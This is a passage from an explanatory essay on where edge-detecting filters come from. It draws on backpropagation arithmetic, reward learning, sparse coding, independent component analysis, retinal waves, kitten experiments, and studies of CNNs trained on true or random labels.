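Here v₁ is the weight on the connection to the first unit above, δ₁ is that unit's δ, and f′(s) is the slope of the lower unit's function at its current input. The derivative for any weight into the lower unit is δ times the input that the weight multiplies. Repeating this down to the first layer gives the derivative for every weight in a single backward pass.

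The calculation needs every later weight and the slope of every unit's function, but it has no noise from random trials. If each step uses only a few examples, some noise remains from the choice of examples, though none from guessing which weight was responsible.

A computer has all this information, but a brain probably doesn't. A neuron would need the strengths of connections further along the pathway, and neuroscientists call the difficulty of getting them there the weight transport problem. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, argue that a brain that learns from detailed errors has to use an imperfect estimate of those connections, so its updates will err in a consistent direction. Reward-based node perturbation needs no such estimate, and its updates are noisy but right on average. Rumelhart and colleagues themselves wrote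 that backpropagation in its existing form was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

Backpropagation also depends on the starting weights. If two hidden units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they receive the same inputs and the same δ, so their weights change in the same way and the units remain duplicates. Small random starting weights prevent this.

### Why a filter is a sum of patches

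The same calculation determines what a first-layer filter can become. Suppose a unit reads a patch X with pixel values x₁ to xₙ, so that its total input *s* is the weighted sum of those pixels. The weight w₁ can affect the loss only by changing *s*, and *s* grows by x₁ when w₁ grows by 1. The derivative for w₁ is therefore δx₁, for w₂ it is δx₂, and so on, with the same δ each time. The change in the whole filter is

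ΔW = −ηδX

This is the patch itself multiplied by a single number. In a convolutional network the same filter reads many places, so one image contributes many patches, each with its own δ. After training on T patches in all, the filter is

W = W₀ + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + … + c_T X_T

where W₀ is the starting filter and each coefficient *c* is −ηδ for that patch at that moment in training.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, give the general version for any linear layer trained by gradient descent and trace the mathematics to the 1960s. They point out that if an input is orthogonal to every training input (the products of corresponding pixels add up to zero), the layer responds to it as if it had never been trained, because only W₀ contributes.

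The training signal enters this sum through the coefficients. It can change the size or sign of a patch's contribution, but it can't add a pattern that the patches don't contain. The coefficients also depend on the later weights and the slopes, since δ includes both. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, every δ it receives is zero and its filter doesn't change, however informative the signal is.

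This is strictly true only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a variant that scales the step for each weight separately, can produce filters that are not exact sums of patches. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, keeps the sum but gradually removes the starting filter from it.

REINFORCE and node perturbation also multiply a unit's inputs by a number, so they build filters from patches too. Each weight perturbation update is instead a random pattern, and the patches emerge only in the average over many updates. Züge and colleagues observed this difference in their networks, where weight perturbation also changed weights that were irrelevant to the task because their inputs were always zero, whereas node perturbation did not change them. Whether inputs supply the directions therefore depends both on how units add up their inputs and on whether the learning rule makes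 use of this.

### An edge filter from four pixels

A single linear unit shows how the signal and the inputs together change the weights. Its input X is four pixels in a row, and its weights all start at 0. The step size is 0.5 and the loss is ½(y − d)², where *y* is the unit's output and *d* is the label. The derivative of the loss with respect to *y*, written δ, is y − d, so each step changes the weights by 0.5(d − y)X.

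The two training patches are (1,1,0,0), which is light on the left half, and (0,0,1,1), which is light on the right half. The first has the label +1 and the second has the label −1.

For the first patch the output is 0 and the label is +1, so the filter changes by 0.5 × (1,1,0,0) and becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The second patch has no light pixels in the left half, so the output is again 0. The label is −1, and the change is −0.5 × (0,0,1,1). The filter is now

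(0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5)

This is a small edge detector. It gives +1 for the first patch, −1 for the second and 0 for a row that is light all over. Both training answers are exactly right, so the error is zero and learning stops.

If the patches stay the same but the second label changes to +1, the first step is the same, but the second adds 0.5 × (0,0,1,1), and the filter becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This filter gives the correct +1 for both patches, but it only measures total brightness, and its response to a uniformly light row is 2. The two runs have the same inputs, architecture, starting weights and learning rule, so the labels alone explain why one produced an edge detector and the other did not.

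But the inputs limit which filters the labels can produce. In both patches the first two pixels are equal, and so are the last two. Every sum of these patches therefore has the form (a, a, b, b), and the labels affect only the values of *a* and *b*. Starting from zero weights, no labels, including random ones, would produce a filter for fine stripes such as (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The match between neighbouring pixels comes entirely from the inputs.

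The starting weights can also have a permanent effect on the final weights. Suppose the unit starts at (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0) instead of zero. Its output for both patches is still 0, because 0.3 and −0.3 cancel. With labels +1 and −1, the same two steps lead to (0.8, 0.2, −0.5, −0.5). This lopsided filter also gives exactly +1 and −1, so the error is zero and the weights stop changing.

If the unit's output passes through another connection with a fixed weight of −1 before it is compared with the label, every δ changes sign, and labels +1 and −1 produce the filter (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This filter detects the opposite edge, and the later weight reverses the sign of its output to match the labels. The label alone therefore doesn't determine even the sign of a filter, which also depends on the rest of the network.

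### The same step with a reward

Suppose the unit receives a reward instead of a label. It now has to choose between two answers, 1 and 0, and it chooses 1 with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

where *s* is again its total input. For this kind of unit, Williams shows that REINFORCE with no baseline reduces to

ΔW = ηr(y − p)X

where *y* is the answer the unit happened to choose. Let the right answer be 1 for the first patch and 0 for the second, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

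With all weights at 0, *p* is 0.5. If the unit receives the first patch and answers 1, the filter changes by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1,1,0,0) and becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0). This step is in the same direction as the one the label produced, but half as long. If the unit answers 0, the reward is 0 and the filter doesn't change. Since the unit answers 1 half the time, the average step is a quarter of the one the label produced.

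A right answer to the second patch then changes the filter by 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) × (0,0,1,1), which brings it to (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Reward has produced the same edge shape as labels did, but only because both guesses were right.

Much of the disadvantage comes from the choice of rewards. If the reward for a wrong answer is −1 instead of 0, the first patch leads to the same step whichever answer the unit gives. The coefficient for a wrong answer is then 0.5 × (−1) × (0 − 0.5) = 0.25, the same as for a right one. This happens because there are only two possible answers, so the verdict is as informative as the label.

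### Does perception need more than a reward?

Byrnes also argues that reward learning should play no part in how the brain processes sensory input, for two reasons. One is wishful thinking, the same problem that could teach the camper not to see spiders. The brain might learn to see a beautiful ocean everywhere because the sight is rewarding. The other reason is that a reward gives less guidance than prediction errors do. A system that predicts its next input gets a vector of errors, one for each thing it predicted, whereas a reward is a single number. Byrnes compares the errors to a teacher who tells a student to use shorter paragraphs, and the reward to one who says only that the essay was bad.

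He has since limited the claim to low-level processing and the direct role of reward, and warns that he may no longer agree with all of it.

The derivation weakens the argument from dimensions, at least for artificial networks. A cat classifier with one output also has a one-dimensional error, the difference between the probability it gave and the right answer. Backpropagation turns this error into a different δ for each hidden unit, and multiplying each δ by the input values in the patch gives a different change for each weight. The same happens when the error at the output comes from a reward. A network can therefore form an edge filter without receiving a vector of errors from outside.

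Yet Byrnes is right that a vector gives more guidance than a single number. When there is only one output, the δ of a hidden unit directly below it is the output's δ multiplied by that unit's outgoing weight and slope. For a given input, changing the signal therefore multiplies all these values by the same positive or negative factor, and can't adjust one hidden unit's correction independently of the others. If the network has to predict a thousand pixels, each pixel has its own error, and these errors can combine into many different patterns of correction. That should make learning faster and the features less dependent on the current values of later weights.

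His argument is also stronger for brains than for computers. Without access to later connections, a brain couldn't use backpropagation to turn one reward into separate corrections. It would have to broadcast the reward and average away the noise, as in Chung's slow network. Inoue's results suggest this could eventually work for a small visual task, but an animal can't look at the same images 30,000 times before it learns to see.

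Whether a system learns wishful thinking depends on where its reward comes from. Suppose the four-pixel unit's answer 1 means "ocean", and the unit gets a reward of 1 whenever it gives that answer. If it answers 1 to both patches, each patch adds a quarter of itself to the filter, which becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This is the uniform filter again, and further rewards strengthen it until the unit answers "ocean" to almost everything. In the earlier example, the reward depended on whether the answer was right, and the unit learned to distinguish the patches. Similarly, a squirrel that sees nuts everywhere stays hungry, because its reward depends on food reaching its stomach. The danger arises when the system's own perception generates the reward, as in the camper's case.

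Byrnes's anatomical evidence is that the basal ganglia, which are central to reward learning, send signals to the frontal lobe but mostly not to the sensory areas. He acknowledges an exception in the inferotemporal cortex, which is involved in recognising objects. Experiments have also found effects of reward in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. In one, macaques had to look at a dot whose colour indicated the size of their reward, and that size affected the activity of neurons there. Byrnes attributes this to attention, since a monkey may look more intently at a more valuable dot. The neurons with strong reward effects also tended to have strong attention effects, which fits his explanation but doesn't rule out a direct role for reward.

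A commenter objected that people learn to see differently as they acquire a skill. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, for example, could tell by looking that a premature baby was developing an infection, sometimes before tests detected it. Byrnes replied that reward could guide where people look and what they attend to, while the visual system still learned by prediction, but faster for whatever had their attention. In the formula ΔW = −ηδX, prediction errors would determine δ, but reward would influence the step size η and the choice of patches X. If attention tripled the step size for one patch, the same error on that patch would change the filter three times as much. So even on Byrnes's account, reward can affect what a filter becomes without supplying the error that trains it.

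## Edge detectors that arise without any outcome signal

Edge detectors also appear in systems that receive no reward, verdict or label. An outcome signal therefore isn't necessary for them to form, though it may contribute to them in the cat classifier.

### The cells and the formula

Physiologists found edge detectors in animals long before engineers trained any. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single brain cells in anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of light on a screen in front of the animals. A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can change its firing. In 233 of 303 cortical cells, the field had areas where light raised the firing rate next to areas where light lowered it, with straight boundaries between them. They called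 these simple cells. Light over the whole field had little or no effect because the effects of the two kinds of area cancelled, much as the weights of the Sobel kernel do.

Seventeen of these cells had just one area of each kind. They responded best when a light-dark boundary fell exactly on the line between the two areas, and much less if the boundary moved or turned slightly. Other simple cells had a narrow strip between two flanks and preferred a slit of light or a dark bar. Cells at earlier stages, in the retina and the relay station between retina and cortex, have circular fields and respond about equally to a line at any angle.

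A single formula, the Gabor filter, covers both kinds of simple cell. It is a wave under a bell curve, so it looks like a few light and dark stripes that fade away from the centre. The weight at position (x, y) is

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²)/2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + ψ)

Here *u* is the distance from the centre measured across the stripes and *v* is the distance along them. For a filter turned by an angle θ, u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The bell has width σ and an elongation that depends on γ, and the wave has length λ. The phase ψ shifts the wave relative to the bell. At ψ = 0 the wave peaks at the centre, and the filter detects bars. The filter detects edges at ψ = −90°, where the wave is zero at the centre, positive on one side and negative on the other. With λ = 4 and σ = 1, the weights at u = −1, 0 and 1 are −0.61, 0 and 0.61, a scaled copy of the top row of the Sobel kernel.

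Jones and Palmer (1987) concluded that the Gabor function describes most spatial aspects of simple cells' receptive fields reasonably accurately. Researchers often use "edge filter" loosely for all Gabor-like filters, including those that detect bars.

### What correlation leaves out

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, and principal component analysis uses these correlations to learn filters. It finds the pattern along which image patches vary most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), applied it to natural images. The patterns spread over the whole patch, and most did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell. Images with the same correlations but no contours produced patterns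 that looked the same.

One can write any image as a sum of waves, and an edge is a place where waves of many lengths line up. Correlations between pairs of pixels depend on how strong each wave is, but not on where the waves line up. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) write in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* that an image looks like noise if one removes the information about alignment, but remains recognisable if one evens out the strengths. They credit the neuroscientist Horace Barlow with the idea that edges are "suspicious coincidences".

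Two-pixel patches are enough to show the difference. Let 0 be mid-grey, with positive numbers lighter and negative numbers darker. In one world, exactly one pixel in each patch differs from grey, so the four equally common patches are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In the other world, patches are either uniform, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), or contain an edge, (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). In both worlds, each pixel has a variance of about ½ and the two pixels are uncorrelated, so a method that uses only correlations can't distinguish the worlds.

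Each patch can be described as a weighted sum of two building blocks, and the total size of the coefficients depends on which blocks are used. If the blocks are single pixels, the total is 1 for a patch from the first world and 1.42 for a patch from the second. If the blocks are a uniform patch and an edge, the totals are reversed. A learner that tries to keep this total low will choose single pixels in the first world and the edge block in the second, without being told what any patch shows.

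### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field's method works on the same principle. It describes each patch *I* as a weighted sum of building blocks φ, with coefficients *a*, and minimises

E = Σ(I − Σaφ)² + λ ΣS(a/σ)

The symbols λ and σ have new meanings here. The first term adds up the squared error of the reconstruction over all pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, in which *S* might be log(1 + x²) or the absolute value of *x*, σ sets the scale and λ sets the penalty's weight. For two descriptions with the same total variance, the penalty is lower for the sparser one, meaning the one with fewer active coefficients.

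Learning alternates between two steps. The program first holds the blocks fixed and finds the best coefficients for each patch. It then changes each block in proportion to a(I − Î), averaged over many patches, where a is the block's coefficient, I is the patch and Î is its reconstruction. An active block therefore moves towards what the reconstruction missed.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 blocks on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. The blocks started at random values and settled after about 400,000 presentations. By then, nearly all had become small oriented patterns at various scales, which together covered the range of positions and orientations. Their average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells, so the match was good but not exact.

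They concluded that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are "sufficient to account for the principal spatial properties" of simple cells. Their control experiments suggest that these objectives are sufficient only when the images contain edges. The program learned single pixels when they trained it on artificial images of scattered bright pixels, and it learned gratings, which are regular stripes across the whole patch, when they built the images from a few gratings.

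### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski instead looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one output gives no information about the others. This is a stronger condition than zero correlation. The search for such filters is called independent component analysis.

Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees and leaves. Their program adjusted 144 filters by a rule that uses only the filters' outputs and current weights. Their earlier account, *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, reports 106 oriented filters, 37 small checkerboards and one filter for overall brightness. Training from several random starting points gave similar results, so the starting weights seem to matter little here.

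Independence and sparseness are different aims. In the two-pixel world of edges, the pixels are already independent, because knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the other, but a description that uses the edge is sparser. Bell and Sejnowski suggest that the two methods agree on photographs because both find outputs that may be as sparse as possible. They also acknowledge that their version assumes outputs that are usually near zero and occasionally large, so some preference for sparseness was built in.

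Other methods produce similar filters. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* reports filters much like Bell and Sejnowski's from a network that learns the probability of image patches. In *Independent Component Analysis in Spiking Neurons*, a simulated neuron with several forms of plasticity developed an oriented filter from natural scenes. Hyvärinen, Gutmann and Hoyer (2005), in *Statistical model of natural stimuli predicts edge-like pooling of spatial frequency channels*, analysed the outputs of model cortical cells and obtained features that combined fine and coarse detail at the same place and orientation, as a real edge does.

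It is less clear how much an animal would gain from such filters. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, note that some earlier studies found the structure beyond correlations insignificant, while others reported that independent components gave an extra gain of more than 100%. The filters' match with real cells is also in some doubt. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* cites Dario Ringach's finding of important differences between independent components and macaque receptive fields.

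### Isn't sparseness a training signal too?

Reconstruction error is itself a training signal, and a very detailed one, because its target is the whole patch. These experiments therefore show that edge filters can arise without a signal that scores an outcome in the world, but not that they can arise without any training signal. A code for a patch of fur gets the same score whether the fur belongs to a cat or a cushion, and whether or not anyone ever acts on the code.

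Explaining the edge block requires both the objective and the images. In the two-pixel worlds, both pairs of building blocks reconstruct every patch perfectly, so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish them. The penalty is lower for one pair in the first world and for the other pair in the second.

A more difficult objection is that researchers already knew which filters they wanted. Olshausen and Field mention a series of earlier attempts to learn filters like those of simple cells, none of which had produced a full set. If people keep trying objectives until the filters resemble cortex, they are using their judgement of the result as an outcome signal to choose the program, even though the program doesn't use one when it learns. This weakens the claim that theory predicted simple cells, but it doesn't explain where the edges came from. The penalty log(1 + x²) contains no information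 about orientation, and a penalty of this kind produced single-pixel filters when the images consisted of single pixels.

### Before the eyes open

Many animals can see at birth, and the visual cortex of some already works before their eyes open. Its cells have not yet learned from images of the world, but they already receive input from the retina. Cells in the immature retina fire in bursts and activate their neighbours, which sends waves of activity across it. In *Following the ontogeny of retinal waves*, Maccione, Hennig and colleagues (2014) used an array of 4,096 electrodes to record these waves across the whole retina of mice from birth until eye opening.

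Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, asked whether waves could do the work of photographs. They applied independent component analysis to images from an existing simulation of retinal waves and obtained filters that resembled those of simple cells. They then made simpler patterns of their own:

1. Mark a random share of the points on a grid as excitable.
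2. Pick a random spot and activate every excitable point within a fixed radius.
3. Let a further excitable point join if enough active points lie within that radius of it.
4. Stop when no more points can join.

This produces irregular blobs. A small patch of a blob's border looks like an edge, and the analysis again found oriented filters. It found none with completely random noise, or with noise that had correlations between neighbouring pixels but no borders. The learning method was the same each time, so the difference came from the input.

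Albert and colleagues use the term "innate learning" for the idea that an animal generates its own training images, then goes on learning in the same way from what it sees. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* extended the idea to complex cells, using a method that looks for slowly changing outputs. Many complex cells respond to a line at the right angle over a range of positions.

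These simulations show that retinal waves could train edge detectors, but not that they do. Albert and colleagues point out that in ferrets, retinal waves hardly overlap in time with activity in the visual cortex. This is one reason to look at spontaneous activity deeper in the brain, as *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* does. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Feller, 2009) reviews the direct evidence that waves instruct wiring, but that evidence concerns how connections from the two eyes separate, not orientation selectivity.

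The review *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted fibres from the retina to the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex then developed groups of cells tuned to orientation. The review treats this as showing that the statistics of spontaneous input could determine the early layout of cortex. The experiment is strong evidence that input matters, but the rerouted fibres carry spontaneous waves before the eyes open and images afterwards, so only measurements from before eye opening would separate their effects.

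### Kittens raised among stripes

If visual input shapes the detectors, then unusual input should change them. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported this effect in kittens. They kept the kittens in the dark except for some hours a day in a cylinder painted with stripes, vertical for some kittens and horizontal for others. The cortical cells they later recorded mostly preferred orientations close to the one the kitten had seen, and they found none tuned to the perpendicular orientation.

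Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the experiment in 1975, taking precautions against bias in how they sampled cells, and did not find the effect. In 1999 Frank Sengpiel, Petra Stawinski and Tobias Bonhoeffer imaged the cortex of kittens raised with stripes, so they did not have to rely on a few recorded cells. Up to twice as much cortex responded to the orientation a kitten had seen as to the perpendicular one, but some cells still responded to orientations the kitten had never seen.

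Such a bias could arise because cells change their preference towards the stripes, or because cells tuned to other orientations stop responding for lack of use. In the second case, experience only removes detectors that formed some other way. Sengpiel and colleagues thought that some cells had changed their preference. But some cells still responded to orientations the animals had not seen, so visual experience doesn't fully explain the cells' tuning.

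### Selectivity without training

Some selectivity requires no learning. For example, a unit with the random weights (0.9, −0.2, −0.6, 0.1) has a response of 0.7 to a row of pixels that is light on the left, (1, 1, 0, 0), and −0.5 to one that is light on the right, (0, 0, 1, 1). An experimenter who showed the unit only those two rows would call it selective for one edge, but its response to the meaningless pattern (1, 0, 0, 1) is higher, at 1.0. Random weights almost always prefer some stimuli to others, so a preference for one edge over another is weak evidence of an edge detector unless the unit is also tested on other patterns.

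The same caution applies to a more striking case. Baek, Song and colleagues reported in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) that some units in a network with random weights responded more to faces than to other objects. A network with several layers and many units contains many random combinations of weights, and experimenters can search for the ones that respond to faces. This makes the finding less mysterious, but it is still relevant because later training could strengthen such units instead of building them from nothing.

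Architecture can produce more orderly filters than chance does. Albert and colleagues describe a model by Ringach in which a cortical cell gets its input from neighbouring retinal cells, some of which respond to light at the centre of their field and others to darkness there. If two adjacent retinal cells are of opposite kinds, the cortical cell prefers light in one area and darkness in the area beside it. Hubel and Wiesel's edge cells have the same layout, which in the model comes from the arrangement of the retina without any training images.

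Ralph Linsker's 1986 model, which combines architecture with learning, developed orientation-selective cells in several layers, starting from uncorrelated noise. This is consistent with the finding that random noise trains no structured filters, because the layers make the noise correlated. If three inputs vary independently with a variance of 1, and one unit adds the first and second while its neighbour adds the second and third, each sum has a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is ½. The next layer can learn from this correlation, which comes from the overlap in wiring.

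### Does natural selection supply the outcome signal?

Someone who thinks outcomes explain edge detectors can still appeal to evolution, because fitness, roughly the number of offspring an animal leaves, is about as coarse as a win or a loss. The Gabor function captures position and detail together about as precisely as possible, and Jones and Palmer conclude from its good fit that an optimal strategy seems to have "evolved".

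Whether fitness counts as a training signal depends on what the learning system is. Selection makes some genes more common in a population, so fitness is an outcome signal for the population, but not for a kitten, whose brain connections don't change when another cat has more offspring. Byrnes makes a related distinction in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He grants that evolution is an outer algorithm that edits the brain through the genome, but he prefers to compare the genome to the code engineers write to train a network, and learning within a lifetime to the training itself.

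On that comparison, what fitness explains depends on how newborn animals get their edge detectors. If Ringach's model is right, genes that affect the retina's layout affect the filters fairly directly, and selection could have favoured those genes because the filters were useful. If Albert and colleagues are right, selection could explain why the retina produces waves and why the cortex has a learning rule that can use them. The oriented filters would then come from the borders of the waves.

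Selection might also have favoured the waves for a different reason, since they help to sort the connections from the two eyes. Albert and colleagues note that spontaneous activity also occurs in the developing auditory system, the hippocampus and the spinal cord, where there are no visual edges to detect. The first edge detectors could then be spandrels, by-products of activity that evolved for general wiring. The good fit of the Gabor function doesn't rule this out, because sparse coding produces similar filters from random starting values in a program that did not evolve.

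Fitness also does not explain differences that arise within a lifetime. Two kittens from one litter, one raised among vertical stripes and the other among horizontal ones, have the same evolutionary history. If their cortices differ in the way Sengpiel and colleagues found, the stripes explain the difference, although that history can explain why both brains were able to adapt.

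## Edge detectors in networks trained on labels or rewards

The best-known learned edge filters belong to AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on ImageNet in 2012 with the class label of each photograph as the only training signal. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colour channels. After training, many of the filters were striped patterns at various angles and scales, much like Gabor filters, and others were blobs of colour.

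The architecture also affected the filters. The designers had to split the network between two processors, with few connections between the halves. In every run, regardless of the random starting weights, one half learned mostly colourless filters and the other mostly coloured ones. Both halves learned from the same photographs and labels, so the training data alone doesn't explain why the two kinds of filter separated.

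Sparse coding produces similar striped filters without labels, but that doesn't show where AlexNet's came from. Researchers have since proposed two explanations for edge filters in classifiers: the task, or the statistics of the images together with the way gradient descent works.

### Filters that match what the output depends on

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) make the case for the task's role in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, where they compare two tables of numbers. The first, the filter covariance, has an entry for each pair of positions in a patch. Each entry is the product of the weights a filter gives to the two positions, summed over all filters. If the matrix W holds one filter per row, the table is WᵀW.

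The second table describes what the network's output depends on. Take one patch of one image and measure how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter. These numbers form a gradient *g*, which has an entry for each pixel rather than for each weight. Multiplying every pair of its entries gives a table called an outer product, written ggᵀ. The average of these tables over all patches and training images is the average gradient outer product. Beaglehole and colleagues propose that in a trained network

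WᵀW ∝ average of ggᵀ

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In other words, the filters amplify whatever in a patch most changes the output.

Some of this agreement is automatic. Suppose a network reads two-pixel patches through a single filter, (1, −1). A patch can affect the output only through that filter, so every gradient is a multiple of (1, −1) and the two tables match even before training. With a second filter, (1, 1), they can differ. The filter covariance is now

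```
2  0
0  2
```

but if the later layers ignore the second filter, the gradients are still multiples of (1, −1), and the other table is proportional to

```
 1  -1
-1   1
```

In a network with dozens of filters, a close match therefore means that the patterns with the largest weights are also the ones the later layers use most.

Beaglehole and colleagues found such a match in AlexNet and in two later families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. Most correlations between the tables were above 0.9, including those for every layer of AlexNet. The correlations were lower in ResNets with random weights, so training improves the match.

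The next experiment tested whether edge detectors require a neural network at all. A kernel machine has no layers of filters. It predicts the label of a new image *x* from its similarity to the training images:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + …

Here K is a formula for similarity, and solving a system of linear equations gives the weights α. Beaglehole and colleagues used versions of K that compare images patch by patch using a matrix M, which at first treats all pixels alike. After solving for the weights, their program replaced M with the average gradient outer product of *f* and solved again, for up to five rounds.

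They trained this machine on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs. After training, the strongest patterns in M resembled edge detectors. When they applied M to ImageNet photographs, it picked out the edges of very different objects. They conclude that edge detectors come from "the underlying nature of the task" rather than from particular architectures.

The kernel machine is good evidence that edge detectors don't depend on backpropagation or on layers of units, although it does share one design feature with convolutional networks, which is that it compares images patch by patch. But "task" here covers both the photographs and the labels. Beaglehole and colleagues compared different kinds of model, which can't show how much the photographs and the labels each contribute to the edge detectors.

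The procedure can evidently produce edge detectors even where they hardly improve accuracy. On house numbers, learning M raised the kernel machine's accuracy from 81.38% to 85.02%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the machine also learned edge detectors, but its accuracy rose only from 67.74% to 67.97%.

### Filters from meaningless labels

Chowers and Weiss trained networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels. A large network can memorise such labels even though they carry no information about the pictures. If edge filters form because they help a network recognise objects, networks trained this way should not develop them.

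To compare two sets of filters, Chowers and Weiss used the principal components of the image patches, the patterns along which the patches vary most. In photographs these components look like waves, and the coarsest waves vary most. The energy profile of a set of filters measures its sensitivity to each component:

eᵢ² = average over filters of (w · uᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the component, and w · uᵢ is the sum of the component's pixel values, each multiplied by the corresponding filter weight. Random starting filters are about equally sensitive to all components. After training, the filters are most sensitive to waves of intermediate fineness.

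Training on random labels produced nearly the same profile as training on true ones. For VGG11, the two profiles had a correlation of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100, and 0.96 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. On all three datasets, replacing the true labels with random ones changed the profile less than replacing VGG with ResNet. The true labels did make some difference, because the profiles of two networks that learned the same true labels from different starting weights were more closely correlated, at 0.97 to 0.99.

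Chowers and Weiss found that VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 do about as well with a frozen random first layer as with a learned one, on both new images and the training images. The later layers learn to compensate, which is possible because a patch of three by three pixels in three colours contains only 27 numbers. Sixty-four random filters, a typical number for VGG, will almost certainly preserve those numbers apart from what the function *f* removes. The next layer can then build useful features from the random outputs.

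Chowers and Weiss point out that a method such as genetic programming, which searches for any weights with a low loss, would therefore not be expected to arrive at the profile they measured. The explanation must involve how gradient descent changes the weights.

### What one step does with random labels

One step of training is enough to show how random labels can produce structured filters. Suppose all first-layer weights start at 0, the network's output is also 0, and every patch has the same influence on the output. The error for each image is then proportional to its label *y*, and a step on the whole training set changes every filter by a multiple of

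y₁S₁ + y₂S₂ + … + yₙSₙ

where S₁ is the sum of all the patches in the first image. This is the earlier formula for a filter as a sum of patches, with the labels as coefficients. The filter covariance is therefore proportional to

Σ yₚy_q SₚS_qᵀ

where the sum runs over all pairs of images *p* and *q*, including each image paired with itself.

Beaglehole and colleagues derive this expression to prove that their two tables match exactly after one step. They don't discuss random labels, but the expression shows what to expect from them. Let a coin toss give each image the label +1 or −1. For two different images, the product of the labels is +1 as often as −1, so those terms average to zero over many random labellings. When an image is paired with itself, the product is always 1. The expected filter covariance is then proportional to

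S₁S₁ᵀ + S₂S₂ᵀ + … + SₙSₙᵀ

If the patches within each image are also uncorrelated, this becomes the sum of xxᵀ over every patch *x* in the training set. Nearby patches in real photographs are correlated, so this last step is only an approximation.

For example, take four images with one two-pixel patch each: (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). As before, 0 is mid-grey. The outer products add up to

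```
10   6
 6  10
```

The squared sensitivity is 16 along the uniform pattern (0.71, 0.71) and 4 along the edge pattern (0.71, −0.71). The variances of the patches along the two patterns have the same 4 to 1 ratio. So on average the random labels add nothing, and the filters take on the statistics of the inputs.

Other labels can produce a very different filter from the same images. If the first three patches are labeled +1 and the last is labeled −1, the two uniform patches cancel, the two edge patches reinforce each other, and the sum is (2, −2). The result is an edge filter because these labels depend on which side is lighter.

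The one-step proof works for any labels, including random ones. A match between the filter covariance and the average gradient outer product therefore shows that the filters fit the function the network computes, even though the network could simply have memorised random labels. The match is not evidence that the meaning of the labels produced the filters.

### How training whitens the patches

After one step with random labels, filters are most sensitive to whatever varies most, which in photographs is overall brightness and coarse shading. Real networks end up most sensitive to finer patterns. Chowers and Weiss explain this with a simplified network that has one layer of linear filters and averages their outputs over the whole image. They assume that the labels are uncorrelated with the individual components of the patches. With small starting weights and a very large number of patches,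 the sensitivity to a component after *t* steps is then

eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ) / λᵢ

where λᵢ² is the variance of the patches along that component and η is the step size.

Let the step size be 0.05, and let a strong component have a variance of 10 and a weak one a variance of 0.1. The formula gives the following sensitivities, up to a common factor:

| Steps | Strong component | Weak component | Ratio |
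|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.016 | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.155 | 2 to 1 |
| 21 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.316 | 1.247 | 1 to 4 |
| no limit | 0.316 | 3.162 | 1 to 10 |

The ratio reverses because of how gradient descent fits chance correlations. In any finite training set, even random labels have a small covariance with each component, whose typical size is proportional to the component's standard deviation λ. The first step changes each component's weight in proportion to this covariance, so strong components get larger weights. But the final, best-fitting weight is the covariance divided by the variance, which is proportional to λ/λ², or 1/λ, so weak components need larger weights because their values are small.

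At the end, the sensitivity times the standard deviation is 1 for both components (0.316 × 3.162 and 3.162 × 0.316). A transformation that gives every component the same variance and leaves them uncorrelated is called whitening. Some theories of early vision propose whitening as a goal because it removes the redundancy between neighbouring pixels. Here it arises even though no term in the loss rewards it.

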